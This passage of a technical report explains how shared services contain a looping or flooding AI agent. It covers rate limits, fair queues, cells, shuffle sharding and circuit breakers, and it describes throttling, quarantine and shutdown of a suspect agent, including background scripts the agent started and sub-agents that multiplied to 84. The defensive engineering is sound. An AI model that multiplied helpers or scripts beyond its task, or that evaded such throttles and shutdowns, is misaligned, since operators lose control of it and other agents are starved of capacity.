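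This restriction would also contain the load in the delegation example, where one agent's sub-agents multiplied until there were 84. If the sub-agents couldn't get their own slots, they would have to share five searches per second with the original agent. That would protect the other nineteen agents, but it would also severely limit a large team that had a good reason to exist.

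## How much can rate limits and fair queues guarantee?

A timetable protects every agent, but it leaves idle agents' slots unused and makes busy agents wait. Rate limits and fair queues are less strict. A rate limit caps how much each agent may send but doesn't fix when. A fair queue controls whose request goes next, without setting a cap. Either would contain the looping agent in the twenty-agent example, but they handle idle capacity and sudden bursts of legitimate work differently.

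### The token bucket

A token bucket is a counter that the service keeps for each agent. It starts at b, the burst allowance, and refills at r per second, never rising above b. When a request arrives, the service checks the counter:

- If it is at least 1, the service accepts the request and subtracts 1.
- If it is below 1, the service refuses the request and leaves the counter alone.

On networks, where packets vary in size, a packet of size S needs S tokens, as the textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* explains.

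An agent can have at most b tokens saved at the start of any period, and it gains at most rt more over the next t seconds. The service therefore accepts at most

b + rt

requests from it in any t seconds. Wroclawski (1997), in *Specification of the Controlled-Load Network Element Service*, an internet standard, applies this bound to all time periods, so a sender can't get around it by choosing its moment.

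Suppose the search service sets r = 5 and b = 10 for each agent. The looping agent, at 200 requests per second, uses up its saved tokens in about a twentieth of a second and then gets 5 answers per second. In the first minute the service accepts at most 310 of its 12,000 requests. The total load is 62 requests per second, and the average wait in the M/M/1 model is 16 milliseconds, compared with 15 normally. The limit hardly affects the healthy agents. If each sends 3 requests per second at random moments, the service refuses about one in 17,000 of their requests.

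In the long run, twenty agents with r = 5 can load the service with at most 100 requests per second, which is exactly its capacity. But if they all spend their burst allowance at once, 200 requests arrive together and the last one waits two seconds. This is the worst case, so no agent waits more than about two seconds, whatever the others do.

The queue might not shrink after the burst, though. If all twenty agents keep sending 5 requests per second, the service receives 100 requests per second and answers 100, so every later request also waits two seconds. Wroclawski warns of this and requires networks to have some extra bandwidth for clearing bursts. If the agents return to their normal combined rate of 60 requests per second, the queue empties in five seconds.

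These guarantees depend on each agent having its own bucket. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a single token bucket for all the agents that share an API key. This keeps the group within its provider's limit, but it doesn't protect the agents from each other. If the twenty agents shared one bucket that refilled at 100 tokens per second, their 257 requests would compete for those tokens, and the healthy agents would again get answers to only 39% of their requests.

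### Windows and concurrency limits

A fixed window is simpler. The service counts each agent's requests, refuses any above the limit, and resets the count at the start of every minute. A limit of 300 per minute allows the same average rate as r = 5. But an agent could send 300 requests in the last second of one minute and 300 in the first second of the next. The service would accept all 600 in two seconds, which is twice the per-minute limit and three times what it can answer in that time.

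A sliding window avoids this by counting back from the moment each request arrives. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, has a "fixed-window" rule, but its formula counts the requests accepted in the last W seconds, which makes it a sliding window with no boundary to exploit. However, an agent can still use its whole allowance at once. If all twenty agents did, 6,000 requests would arrive together, a full minute of work. A token bucket lets operators allow 300 requests per minute and still limit bursts to ten.

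A concurrency limit caps how many requests an agent may have in progress. With a limit of n and requests that take s seconds each, the agent can send at most n/s requests per second. An agent limited to one search at a time could therefore send 100 per second to an idle service, but would slow down automatically when the service was busy. In the M/M/1 model, the looping agent would get the 43 answers per second that the others left unused, and the others' average wait would rise to 37 milliseconds. With a limit of five searches at a time, their average wait would rise to 130 milliseconds.

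Concurrency limits are useful for calls to language models because a long call counts against the limit until it finishes. They don't cap the total number of short calls, so services often need rate limits too. AWS recommends rate and burst limits for each customer of an agent system, together with a cap on simultaneous model calls.

The right cap also changes with the condition of the service. The proxy that Agyemang and colleagues built adjusts its cap the way internet connections adjust their speed. It adds half a request after each interval with fast enough replies, and halves the cap when replies are slow or an error occurs. An error would reduce a cap of 4 to 2, and recovery would take four good intervals. This protects the provider from the group, but all the agents behind the proxy share the cap, so a looping agent can still use most of it.

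### What the limits should add up to

When the limits add up to the service's capacity, as they do with r = 5, the service refuses requests it could easily answer. An agent that suddenly needs 20 searches gets 10 immediately and has to spread the other 10 over two seconds, even if nobody else is using the service. An agent that needs 20 searches per second for an hour never gets more than a quarter of them, even though 40% of the capacity is normally idle.

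Operators can set higher limits and rely on the agents not all being busy at once. Suppose r is 10 requests per second, so that the limits add up to twice the capacity, and each agent sends at its limit 30% of the time and nothing otherwise. Its average is still 3 requests per second. The service is overloaded only when more than ten agents are busy at once, which happens 1.7% of the time if their busy periods are independent. If one agent then loops and always sends at its limit, the service is overloaded 3.3% of the time.

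Wroclawski permits networks to overbook to some extent if they have measured how their traffic behaves. The protection is then only statistical, and it assumes that senders act independently, which is doubtful for AI agents. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, agents in the same situation all decided to poll the system. If all twenty agents here were busy at once, they would send 200 requests per second and the service would have to refuse half.

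Fixed limits also become outdated as traffic changes. In *From Static Rate Limiting to Adaptive Traffic Management in Airbnb's Key-Value Store*, Gaonkar, Getz and Cho explain that Airbnb replaced static limits with adaptive controls because traffic to its shared data store can rise several-fold at peak times.

Another solution is to guarantee each agent a modest rate and answer requests above that rate only when there is spare capacity. Wroclawski's standard requires a network to provide the promised service to senders that respect their limits, and to try to deliver other senders' excess traffic if it has the resources. In the search example, every agent would be guaranteed 5 answers per second, and the looping agent would get 38 more because no other agent wanted them.

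### A separate queue for each sender

Fair queueing achieves the same division without anyone choosing a limit. Nagle proposed it in *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage* (1985) for the early internet, where switches sent packets in order of arrival. The computer that sent the most packets got the most capacity, so each computer could gain capacity by sending more, and together they could bring the network to a standstill. Banning such behaviour works only if somebody can enforce the ban. Nagle mentions that Brazil had banned devices that rapidly redialled failed telephone calls.

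Nagle's solution gives each sender its own queue. The switch takes one packet from each queue in turn and skips any that are empty. A sender that floods the switch lengthens its own queue without getting extra turns, so a sender does best by keeping exactly one packet waiting. A looping agent won't respond to that incentive, but the other agents are still protected.

*Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm* (Demers, Keshav and Shenker, 1989) uses max-min fairness as its definition of fairness. An allocation is max-min fair if no user gets more than they ask for and no other allocation that meets this condition would give the worst-off user more. The same must hold for the remaining users as the worst-off user and its share are repeatedly removed.

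This allocation gives agents that request less than an equal share of the capacity everything they request, and divides what is left among the rest. In the example, an equal share is 5. The healthy agents request only 3 each, so they get all 57 of their answers, and the looping agent gets the remaining 43.

Dividing capacity fairly among several busy agents takes more than one step. Suppose seventeen agents each request 3 answers per second and three others request 10, 20 and 200. The seventeen get 51 in total, which leaves 49 of the 100 available, or about 16.3 for each of the other three. One of them requested only 10, so the last two share the remaining 39 and get 19.5 each. The agent that requested 20 gets nearly all of it, even though another requested ten times as much.

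The designs compare as follows when the looping agent sends 200 requests per second. The last column supposes that a healthy agent suddenly needs 20 searches during the flood:

| Design | Looping agent's answers per second | Healthy agents' answers per second | Time to finish the 20 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dropping | 78 | 22 | Depends on retries |
| Five slots each | 5 | 57 | 4 s |
| Token buckets, r = 5 and b = 10 | 5 | 57 | 2 s, with prompt retries |
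| Fair queueing | 43 | 57 | 0.9 s |

Fair queueing is the best of these for the healthy agents because it never leaves capacity idle while work is waiting. But it also gives the looping agent any capacity the others don't use, so it protects a quota or a budget poorly. The looping agent's 43 answers per second would cost its owner about $155 an hour, compared with $18 under the token bucket. If the agents shared the daily allowance of 5.184 million searches, it would run out after 14.4 hours, the same as with no protection. With the token buckets, it would last until about 46 minutes before midnight.

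Fair queueing can also guarantee a maximum delay. *Queuing and Scheduling* summarises the Parekh–Gallager theorem, which applies to a sender that stays within a token bucket of size b and has a guaranteed share g of the capacity. However much traffic others send, its delay is at most b/g plus the time needed to serve one request of the longest kind. An agent with b = 10 and a twentieth of the service (g = 5) never waits longer than 2.01 seconds. Token buckets alone gave nearly the same figure, but only because the service limited all twenty agents. With fair queueing, the guarantee holds even if the other nineteen have no limits.

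Some job queues for cloud software now work this way. Amazon's Simple Queue Service (SQS) added fair queues in July 2025, and InfoQ (2025) contrasted them with platforms that leave fairness to developers. AWS's *Amazon SQS fair queues* gives the example of a customer whose backlog would normally delay everyone. With fair queues, that customer's messages wait longer while other customers' messages continue to move quickly. SQS doesn't limit the rate at which it delivers any customer's messages, and it delivers the backlog whenever it has spare capacity and no other messages to deliver.

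### Whose turn it is, and how long a turn lasts

Taking turns is fair only if the turns are about equally long. In Nagle's scheme a sender with long packets gets more capacity than one with short packets. Demers and colleagues corrected this by imagining a switch that sends one bit from each waiting queue in turn. A packet of size P that starts in round S of this imaginary process finishes in round

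F = S + P,

where S is the current round or the round in which the sender's previous packet finishes, whichever is later. The real switch sends whole packets, always choosing the one with the smallest F.

Suppose the search service measured size in milliseconds of work. If one agent queued 50-millisecond searches and another queued 10-millisecond searches, the first agent's finishing numbers would be 50, 100, 150 and so on, and the second's would be 10, 20, 30 and so on. The second agent would complete about five searches for each of the first agent's, and both would get the same share of the service's time.

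A service that only counted requests would still protect the healthy agents if the looping agent's searches were moderately slow. Each healthy agent needs a turn every third of a second, and one search from each of the nineteen healthy agents takes 190 milliseconds in total. The healthy agents would therefore start to lose answers only if each of the looping agent's searches took more than about 143 milliseconds, fourteen times the normal length.

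A switch can read a packet's length when it arrives, but the resources used by a language model call depend mostly on the length of the reply, which isn't known in advance. *Scheduling the Unschedulable* (2026) gives this as the reason classical fair queueing does not transfer directly to such calls, and builds on recent work that predicts reply lengths well enough to schedule by them.

The scheduler also has to decide who counts as a sender. Demers and colleagues considered several answers, each with a weakness:

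- **The source computer:** a server that many people depend on gets no more than anyone else.
- **The receiver:** a faulty or malicious sender can use up the receiver's share with unwanted packets.
- **The individual process:** users can start more processes to get more capacity.
- **Each pair of source and receiver:** a malicious source can send to many receivers and take a share for each.

Demers and colleagues chose a queue per source-destination pair as the best compromise. A queue per agent would favour owners who run many agents, while a queue per owner would let one looping agent starve its owner's other agents. Some senders deserve more than an equal share, such as a coordinator that searches on behalf of a whole team. The scheduler can give such a sender several turns per round, but Demers and colleagues called the politics of assigning these priorities the "truly vexing problem".

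Whatever unit a fair queue gives turns to, senders must not be able to create new ones. Nagle pointed out that a malicious computer could put many false addresses on its packets and get a turn for each. He treated this as a security problem outside the scope of fair queueing.

Even when senders don't fake their identities, fair queueing doesn't stop them from wasting their own shares of capacity. In one simulation by Demers and colleagues, six file transfers and two interactive connections overloaded a switch. With fair queueing but crude rules for resending lost packets, useful traffic was 12% below the maximum possible, partly because senders kept retransmitting. Demers and colleagues concluded that senders also need sensible rules for slowing down.

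In another simulation, a source sent packets at twice the speed of the outgoing line. When the switch served packets in order of arrival, the flood almost completely shut out a file transfer and an interactive connection. With fair queueing, both got their fair share, and the flooding source got much less than its own because the scheduler also counted dropped packets against its share. Counting drops this way would not change the totals in the search example, since nobody else wants the 43 answers.

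### Policing in aircraft and industrial networks

Aircraft networks use token buckets as guardians. ARINC's *Aircraft Data Network Part 7 Avionics Full Duplex Switched Ethernet (AFDX) Network* (2005), usually called ARINC 664 Part 7, specifies an Ethernet network for flight-critical systems. Each computer sends its frames over virtual links, which are one-way connections from one source to one or more fixed destinations.

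*ARINC 664p7 Traffic Shaping Features* (Nelson, 2021) describes a network that limits traffic on each link at both the sending computer and the switch. The computer sends at most one frame per bandwidth allocation gap, a period of 1 to 128 milliseconds. The switch checks the traffic independently, so a computer that fails to space out its frames can't flood the network.

For each link, the switch keeps an account that holds at most

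s × (1 + J/G)

bytes, where s is the largest permitted frame, G is the gap, and J is the jitter, the amount by which delays along the way may shift a frame. The account refills by s bytes every G. Suppose a link may carry a 500-byte frame every 8 milliseconds, with 4 milliseconds of jitter. Its account holds up to 750 bytes. After one frame, 250 are left, and 4 milliseconds later there are enough for another. That uses up the account, so the next frame has to wait the full 8 milliseconds. As with Broster and Burns's guardian for CAN, a faulty sender can get ahead of schedule by a fixed amount in total, but not by that amount every time.

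If the computer failed and sent 500-byte frames continuously at 100 Mbit/s, the switch would receive 25,000 frames every second, forward 125 of them, and discard the rest.

The sender can't change its limit, because the limit is in the switch's configuration, and an operating switch accepts a new configuration only when a signal shows that the aircraft is on the ground. The sender can't use another computer's allowance either, because the switch identifies the sender by the physical wiring and discards any frame whose link does not belong on the cable it arrived by.

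ARINC intends the switch to limit a faulty flow without blocking it entirely, so discarded frames don't use up the account, whereas Demers and colleagues counted dropped packets against the sender. ARINC's rule is better for an agent that retries. If refused requests also used up tokens, an agent that retried more than five times per second could keep its own bucket empty and never get another answer.

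Limits also have to match the resource they protect. ARINC lets a switch count either bytes or frames. *Leaky bucket algorithms in AFDX* (Yao, Qiu and Kwak, 2009) showed that counting bytes can't enforce the minimum spacing between frames unless all the frames on a link are the same size. With 750 bytes in its account, the link in the example could send seven 100-byte frames back to back. A switch that counts bytes must therefore also discard frames below a set minimum size.

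Several links can share one account, which saves bandwidth when they are unlikely to be active together. ARINC warns that the links are then no longer separated from each other or guaranteed bandwidth, and prefers one account per link for safety. Sharing is safer inside the sending computer, where up to four queues can take turns on one link. Nelson notes that each queue is then guaranteed at least a quarter of the link's bandwidth. An agent's owner could set up similar queues for sub-agents that had to share one rate limit.

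Industrial and car networks have a similar standard, IEEE 802.1Qci, for policing traffic as it enters a switch. A presentation at a 2014 meeting of IEEE 802.1, the group that writes the standard, listed babbling senders and switches among the reasons for this policing. IEEE 802.1's *P802.1Qci* explains that one device exceeding its allocation could spoil the guarantees for every stream on the network, and that switches had no standard way to detect this.

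IEEE (2017) combines two kinds of guardian: a gate that can open and close on a timetable, as in a time-triggered bus, and a flow meter that limits a stream's rate and bursts. When frames exceed the meter's committed rate but stay within its excess rate, the switch either drops them or marks them to be discarded first if the network becomes congested, depending on the settings. Microchip now offers the whole mechanism in switch hardware.

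Operators can also make the switch block a stream completely after a single violation. IEEE leaves this option off by default, and the search service would have good reason to do the same. With it on, each healthy agent would lose its access about every hour and a half, because one in 17,000 of its requests is refused.

A more dangerous default lets frames that match no filter pass through without policing, unless the operator adds a final catch-all filter that leads to a closed gate. On an agent platform, a new or unregistered agent would be like an unmatched frame, and it could flood a service even if all the service's registered users had strict limits.

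### What a refusal costs

An overloaded service can refuse requests as they arrive or accept them and discard some later. Nagle showed why accepting everything fails. If packets expire after a set time and an overloaded switch sends them in order of arrival, they have almost no time left when they leave the switch. They expire at the next switch, and the network delivers nothing. Retries kept the search service overloaded in much the same way, because the service worked on requests their senders had already abandoned.

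ARINC's switches therefore discard any frame that has waited longer than a set maximum. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends refusing new tasks when the queue is full instead of letting it grow indefinitely. An early refusal is usually better for the agent, which can try something else immediately instead of waiting ten seconds for nothing.

Fair queues let the service refuse the looping agent's requests while still accepting those of healthy agents. If each agent can have ten requests waiting, the looping agent fills its queue in less than a tenth of a second, and the service then refuses 157 of its requests per second. A healthy agent has a request refused only if it already has ten waiting. If the queues share storage and it fills up, the designs by Nagle and by Demers and colleagues both drop packets from the longest queue, which is usually the looping agent's.

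A rate limit also blocks legitimate work. An agent that never exceeds its normal 3 requests per second can still violate a limit further along the path if a proxy stalls for four seconds and then releases the twelve delayed requests at once. With b = 10, the service accepts ten and refuses two. ARINC's jitter allowance exists to prevent this kind of mistake.

A single refused request can set an AI agent back by far more than that one request. In one of Agyemang and colleagues' simulations, the API allowed 50 requests per minute and had no other faults. Without the proxy, every agent finished when five ran together, but every agent failed when ten did. In a lighter test with real models on local servers, which queue excess requests instead of refusing them, all ten agents finished even without the proxy.

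Each real coding agent that the team lost had used about 45,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens, the highest price in the team's cost estimates, that is about 68 cents of lost work. If refusing a search that costs a tenth of a cent also caused the loss of an agent, the lost work would be worth about 675 times the price of the search.

A service can avoid much of this by delaying excess requests until the sender has enough tokens. The agent with 20 searches would then get all its answers within two seconds, without an error. The service has to store the waiting requests, so the delay needs a limit. Without one, the queue could grow endlessly, and a looping agent would quickly fill the available space.

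If the service refuses a request, it can tell the agent when to try again. *OpenPort Protocol* recommends a consistent error code with a suggested waiting time, and requires agents to back off on their own if they aren't given a time. With a token bucket, the service can calculate the time exactly. If ten refused searches were all retried every 0.2 seconds, they would need 55 attempts in total, because only one new token would be available each round. If the service gave them different times, from 0.2 to 2 seconds, each would succeed on its next attempt.

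## How can a flood be kept in one part of the system and its sender cut off?

Rate limits and fair queues control what a shared service accepts, but every agent still depends on that one service and on the software that enforces the limits. AWS's *Shuffle Sharding* notes that a flood can overwhelm the throttling mechanism itself. It also describes "poison" requests, which trigger a bug that crashes whichever server handles them. If the search service ran on eight servers, an agent could crash them all by sending the same poison request eight times, and a token bucket with a burst allowance of ten would allow all eight requests.

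Operators can limit such damage by dividing the service so that a flood or a crash reaches only some of the agents. They still have to find the sender and cut it off, preferably without cutting off a healthy agent.

### Separate pools and separate copies

A ship's bulkheads divide its hull into watertight compartments, so a hole floods only one of them. Microsoft's *Bulkhead pattern* applies the idea to software in two ways. A program that calls several services can keep a separate pool of connections for each. A service can also run a separate instance for each client, so a client that sends too much overwhelms only its own instance.

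Suppose a coordinator has 20 connections, which it uses both for searches and for calls to a language model. The search service stops answering, and each search holds its connection for ten seconds before timing out. At three searches per second, all 20 connections are stuck in less than seven seconds, and the coordinator can't reach the model either. If it reserved ten connections for each service, it would lose only its searches. But a burst of model calls would then have to wait even if all the search connections were free, because neither pool can use the other's connections.

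A cell is a complete copy of a service, with its own servers and database, for a fixed group of users. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023) describes a thin router that sends each request to the right cell according to a key, such as the customer's ID.

Suppose the search service has four cells, each with five agents and a capacity of 25 requests per second. The looping agent's cell receives

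4 × 3 + 200 = 212 requests per second

and can answer only 12% of them. The flood therefore harms 4 of the 19 other agents, and the other 15 notice nothing.

Cells leave those four agents worse off, since without them they would have had 39% of their requests answered. AWS asks operators whether they would prefer all customers to have a 5% failure rate or 5% of customers to have a 100% failure rate. The second is better when agents need several answers per task. Suppose a task takes three searches and an agent gives up at the first refusal. Without cells, each of the nineteen agents completes 6% of its tasks, and together they do about as much work as one healthy agent. With cells, fifteen agents complete everything and four complete almost nothing.

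But cells are easier to overload. The looping agent could send 43 requests per second to the undivided service before anybody lost an answer, but only 13 to a cell. Waits under normal load are also longer. If each cell behaves like a single server a quarter as fast as the original, the average wait in the M/M/1 model rises from 15 to 60 milliseconds. To bring it back to 15, each cell would need a capacity of 40 requests per second, or 160 in total, 60% more than the undivided service has.

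With smaller cells, one flood can harm fewer agents, and each cell costs less to test at full load. But a cell has to be big enough for its largest user, and every extra cell is another copy to run. With one agent per cell, each agent would have a capacity of five requests per second, about the same as in the timetable with fixed slots, and likewise couldn't use capacity that the others left idle.

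### Shuffle sharding

Shuffle sharding gives each user a different small set of workers, and these sets can overlap. A worker can be a server, a queue or anything else that handles requests. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* gives an example with eight workers and two per user, which allows 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 different pairs.

Suppose the search service has eight workers that can each answer 12.5 requests per second, and it assigns pairs to agents at random. The looping agent floods both of its workers. For any other agent, there are three possibilities:

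- It shares neither worker with the looping agent, with probability 15/28, because the other six workers form 15 pairs.
- It shares exactly one, with probability 12/28.
- It shares both, with probability 1/28.

An agent that shares one of its two workers with the flooding agent can still get answers from the other, but only if its software tries the second worker when the first one fails. Switching adds little delay if the flooded worker refuses requests immediately, but if it leaves them in a queue, the agent may wait for a timeout each time.

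With random assignment, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of the nineteen agents shares both workers. An operator who keeps a record of assignments can rule this out, since 28 pairs are enough to give each of the twenty agents its own. If each worker serves five agents, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Agents that lose all their workers | Agents that lose one of two | Agents unaffected | Capacity needed to survive one broken worker |
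|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared pool | 19 | 0 | 0 | 69 per second |
| Four cells of two workers | 4 | 0 | 15 | 120 per second |
| Shuffle sharding, random pairs | 0.7 on average | 8.1 on average | 10.2 on average | Depends on the draw |
| Shuffle sharding, no repeated pairs | 0 | 8 | 11 | 72 per second |

The last column covers an ordinary hardware failure at the normal load of 60 requests per second. In a shared pool, the other seven workers take over the broken worker's load. In a cell, one worker has to do the work of two. With shuffle sharding, the broken worker's five agents each have a different second worker, so the extra load is spread over five workers.

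A flood uses more of the spare capacity because it removes two workers. With no repeated pairs, the busiest remaining worker would receive 10.5 requests per second, or 84% of its capacity. AWS says shuffle sharding usually costs nothing extra, but that is true here only because the service normally has 40% of its capacity free. If each agent sent four requests per second instead of three, that worker would receive 14 and also be overloaded.

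With shuffle sharding, two agents that loop at once and share no worker flood four of the eight workers. The other four can answer 50 requests per second, fewer than the 54 that the eighteen healthy agents send. With cells, two agents looping in different cells would harm eight healthy agents but leave the other ten untouched. Shuffle sharding is therefore the better choice if the fault hypothesis allows for only one flooding agent, and cells may be better if it allows for several.

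Larger systems have many more possible sets of servers to assign. Amazon Route 53, which translates domain names into network addresses, has 2,048 virtual name servers and assigns four to each customer's domain. That gives about 730 billion possible sets, enough for AWS to ensure that no two domains share more than two servers. If attackers flood one domain, traffic jumps on its four servers, but every other domain has at least two that are unaffected. Cortex's *Shuffle Sharding* describes the same method in an open-source monitoring system, where one misbehaving customer could otherwise exhaust the memory that every customer needs.

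Shuffle sharding works best when any worker can handle any request. Shared memory stores are harder to divide this way, because both of an agent's workers would need the same up-to-date records. AWS recommends that cells share no data and suggests using shuffle sharding only inside a cell.

### What undoes the separation

Dividing the servers achieves little if the parts still depend on something that one agent can exhaust or break:

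| What the cells share | How a flood in one cell can reach the others |
|---|---|
| A database | Queries from the flooded cell delay everyone's |
| A credential | The provider suspends the key, and every cell loses access |
| A quota | The flooded cell uses up the common allowance |
| The router | The flood passes through it before reaching a cell |
| The control system | A faulty setting goes to every cell at once |
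| Calls between cells | Healthy cells wait for replies from the flooded one |

A quota is easy to overlook because it may belong to another company. Suppose the four cells share a daily allowance of 5.184 million answered searches. The looping agent's cell gets 25 answers per second and the other three get 15 each, for a total of 70. The allowance runs out after about 20.6 hours, and none of the twenty agents gets another answer until midnight. If each cell had a quarter of the allowance, the looping agent's cell would run out after 14.4 hours and the others would last the whole day.

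Cells have to share a router, so AWS advises keeping it as simple as possible. AWS's *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022) adds that a complicated system for matching requests to cells just shifts the problem to that system.

The control system creates cells and moves users between them. AWS says such systems are more likely to fail than the parts that handle requests, so a router should keep its own copy of the assignments and continue working if the control system fails. Software updates also have to be installed in one cell at a time, so that operators have a chance to notice a fault before it reaches the rest.

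Automatic failover can also spread a flood. If the looping agent's cell stopped responding and the router moved all five of the cell's agents to a second cell, the second cell would receive 227 requests per second and the flood would harm nine agents instead of four. AWS warns that cells are not designed to be failover targets.

### Circuit breakers and the wrong target

A circuit breaker stops calls that are likely to fail. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularising the idea. The breaker sits between a caller and a service and has three states:

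1. **Closed:** calls go through, and the breaker counts failures.
2. **Open:** after too many failures, the breaker returns an error immediately and doesn't call the service.
3. **Half-open:** after a waiting period, it lets a trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes. If not, it opens again and the wait restarts.

In Fowler's example, the breaker opens after five failures in a row. Other breakers open when, for example, half of recent calls fail. Fowler also recommends that staff be able to open or close a breaker by hand.

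Breakers keep callers from wasting time on a service that is down, and give the service a chance to recover. They are less useful when the service is busy with another agent's flood. Suppose every healthy agent in the twenty-agent example has a breaker that opens after five failures in a row and then waits ten seconds. During the flood, 61% of requests fail at random, so a healthy agent's breaker opens after about 28 requests, or nine seconds. While the breaker is open, the agent gets no answers, whereas before 39% of its requests were answered, and the looping agent takes the capacity it gives up. If all nineteen breakers were open, the looping agent would get all 100 answers per second.

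The same breaker would work well on the looping agent. With the agent sending 200 requests per second, the breaker would open after about a seventh of a second. The service would recover, the trial call ten seconds later would succeed, and the loop would send about 28 more requests before the breaker opened again. On average, the agent would send just under three requests per second, about its normal rate.

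Fair queueing helps breakers cut off the right agent. It refuses almost 80% of the looping agent's requests and none of the healthy agents', so only the looping agent's breaker would open, after about 11 requests. Without an overload, however, a breaker that counts failures would never stop a loop of 40 successful requests per second, just as CAN's error counters never disconnect a node that sends correct frames.

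A breaker can also undo the separation between cells. Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, gives the example of a database that stores names from A to H on one server, I to R on another and S to Z on a third. If only the first server is overloaded, a breaker for the whole database must either open, which also cuts off Jane and Tracy, whose servers aren't overloaded, or stay closed and do nothing.

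With four cells of five agents, the looping agent's cell refuses 187 requests per second and the others refuse none. Those refusals are 73% of the 257 requests per second across all cells, so a circuit breaker on the router that opened at a 50% failure rate would cut off every agent, including the fifteen in healthy cells. Brooker concludes that cells and breakers are likely to defeat each other, because breakers turn partial failures into complete ones, which cells are meant to prevent.

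A breaker may have to be narrow enough to block requests for a single item. *Method Overloading the Circuit* (Meiklejohn, Stark and colleagues, 2022) describes an outage at the audiobook company Audible that began when the descriptive data for one audiobook was missing. The app treated the error as temporary and retried, and then users retried too. The book was popular enough for these requests to exhaust the service's computing capacity. A breaker for that book alone could have prevented the outage, but a breaker for all audiobooks would have caused an outage by blocking requests for every book.

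To stop a flooding agent, operators need a switch that can cut off a single caller. It has to identify who sent each request, and it should be in the service or in a gateway in front of it, where the agent can't bypass it. A circuit breaker for the whole service stops everyone's calls without any evidence of who caused the trouble.

### Throttling, quarantine and shutdown

Once operators suspect an agent, they can slow it down, separate it from the others or stop it:

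| Response | Speed | Reversibility | Harm if the agent is innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling: lower its rate limit | Immediate and easy to automate | Complete, and the limit can expire by itself | Bursts take longer, but normal work may continue unchanged |
| Quarantine: send its requests to separate capacity | Seconds, if the capacity is ready | Good, because the agent keeps its memory and its work | Slower answers, and perhaps lost contact with other agents |
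| Shutdown: stop the agent and revoke its credentials | Seconds for the agent, longer for programs it started | Poor, because unsaved work is lost | The whole task fails, along with tasks that depend on it |

Speed matters because the healthy agents lose about 35 answers for each second of the flood, or 2,100 a minute. Throttling the looping agent to five requests per second would end the loss immediately. If the suspect turned out to be a healthy agent that sends three requests per second, the limit would hardly affect it.

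Throttling fails when each request is harmful or expensive, as the accounting agent's calls were. Operators would have had to block that agent's access to the paid API until someone checked what it was doing.

AWS recommends that the router have an override table for quarantines, which sends particular users to a particular cell regardless of the normal rule. Route 53 similarly moves domains under attack to dedicated capacity. If the search service reserved one of its eight workers for suspected agents, an innocent agent would still get its three answers per second, and a looping one could get no more than 12.5. However, an eighth of the capacity would sit idle most of the time. AWS also notes that moving a problem user is reactive, so it usually comes too late to prevent all the harm.

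Of the three, only shutdown also stops whatever the agent is doing elsewhere, but it has to cover any background scripts the agent has started as well as the model. Revoking the agent's credentials at the service would also stop requests from the scripts, unless they had another agent's key.

False alarms are a strong reason to start with the mildest response. Suppose a monitor checks each of the twenty agents once a minute and wrongly flags a healthy agent once in every 10,000 checks. At 28,800 checks a day, it raises about three false alarms daily. If a real flood happens once a month, there are about 86 false alarms for each real one, and automatic shutdown would destroy a healthy agent's work on every false one. Shutting down a coordinator would also leave its workers without assignments.

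A service could therefore throttle an agent automatically at the first alarm, quarantine it if it kept sending too much, and leave shutdown to a person unless the harm was growing too fast to wait for one. The stop command also needs its own route, because after a minute of the flood a new request waits 94 seconds in the search service's queue, and a stop command in that queue would wait just as long.

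An agent that has been cut off should also be tested before it is readmitted. If a node fails to transmit correctly, Kopetz and Bauer's Time-Triggered Architecture excludes it until it has restarted in a correct state. A restarted AI agent may look healthy but then read the same input that started its loop. Operators could allow the agent a few requests before restoring its normal limit, as a circuit breaker does in its half-open state.

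### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, one malfunctioning program cost the stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings. The program was not an AI agent, but it failed in a similar way to the looping agent, because it received no signal that its work was done.

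The program, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Before August 1, a technician installed new code on only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function had originally stopped sending orders when the customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that counted completed shares and didn't retest the function. The new code reused the setting that had switched the old function on.

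When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth kept sending orders without regard to how many shares it had already traded. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion in unintended purchases and about $3.15 billion in unintended sales.

Each of Knight's eight servers could trade for the whole firm without a limit of its own, so the servers were not cells, and one faulty server was enough to cause the failure. While the program was still sending orders, Knight's staff looked for the cause and made the failure worse by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function on those too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for such an incident and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

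Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the disabled function, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The monitoring tool didn't display the limit, lagged when trading was heavy and couldn't block orders.

Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million per second, so an automatic stop at the account's limit could have acted within about a second. The stop would have needed to count orders already on their way to the market, which Knight's position limits did not. A simpler check would have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Knight had checks at earlier points, but they could not catch a fault that began after them.

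The harm from Knight's trades spread through prices. In 37 stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Some other traders got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones. The exchanges did not run out of capacity, so this was not a flood that denied others service.

### Control that the customer can't change

The SEC already had a rule against such failures. Rule 15c3-5, the "market access rule", applies to brokers who can send orders directly to an exchange or who let customers do so under the broker's name. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that some customers had been sending orders to exchanges without going through the broker's systems. Some brokers did not check these orders at all, a practice known as "naked" access, and some may have relied on customers'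 assurances that they had their own controls.

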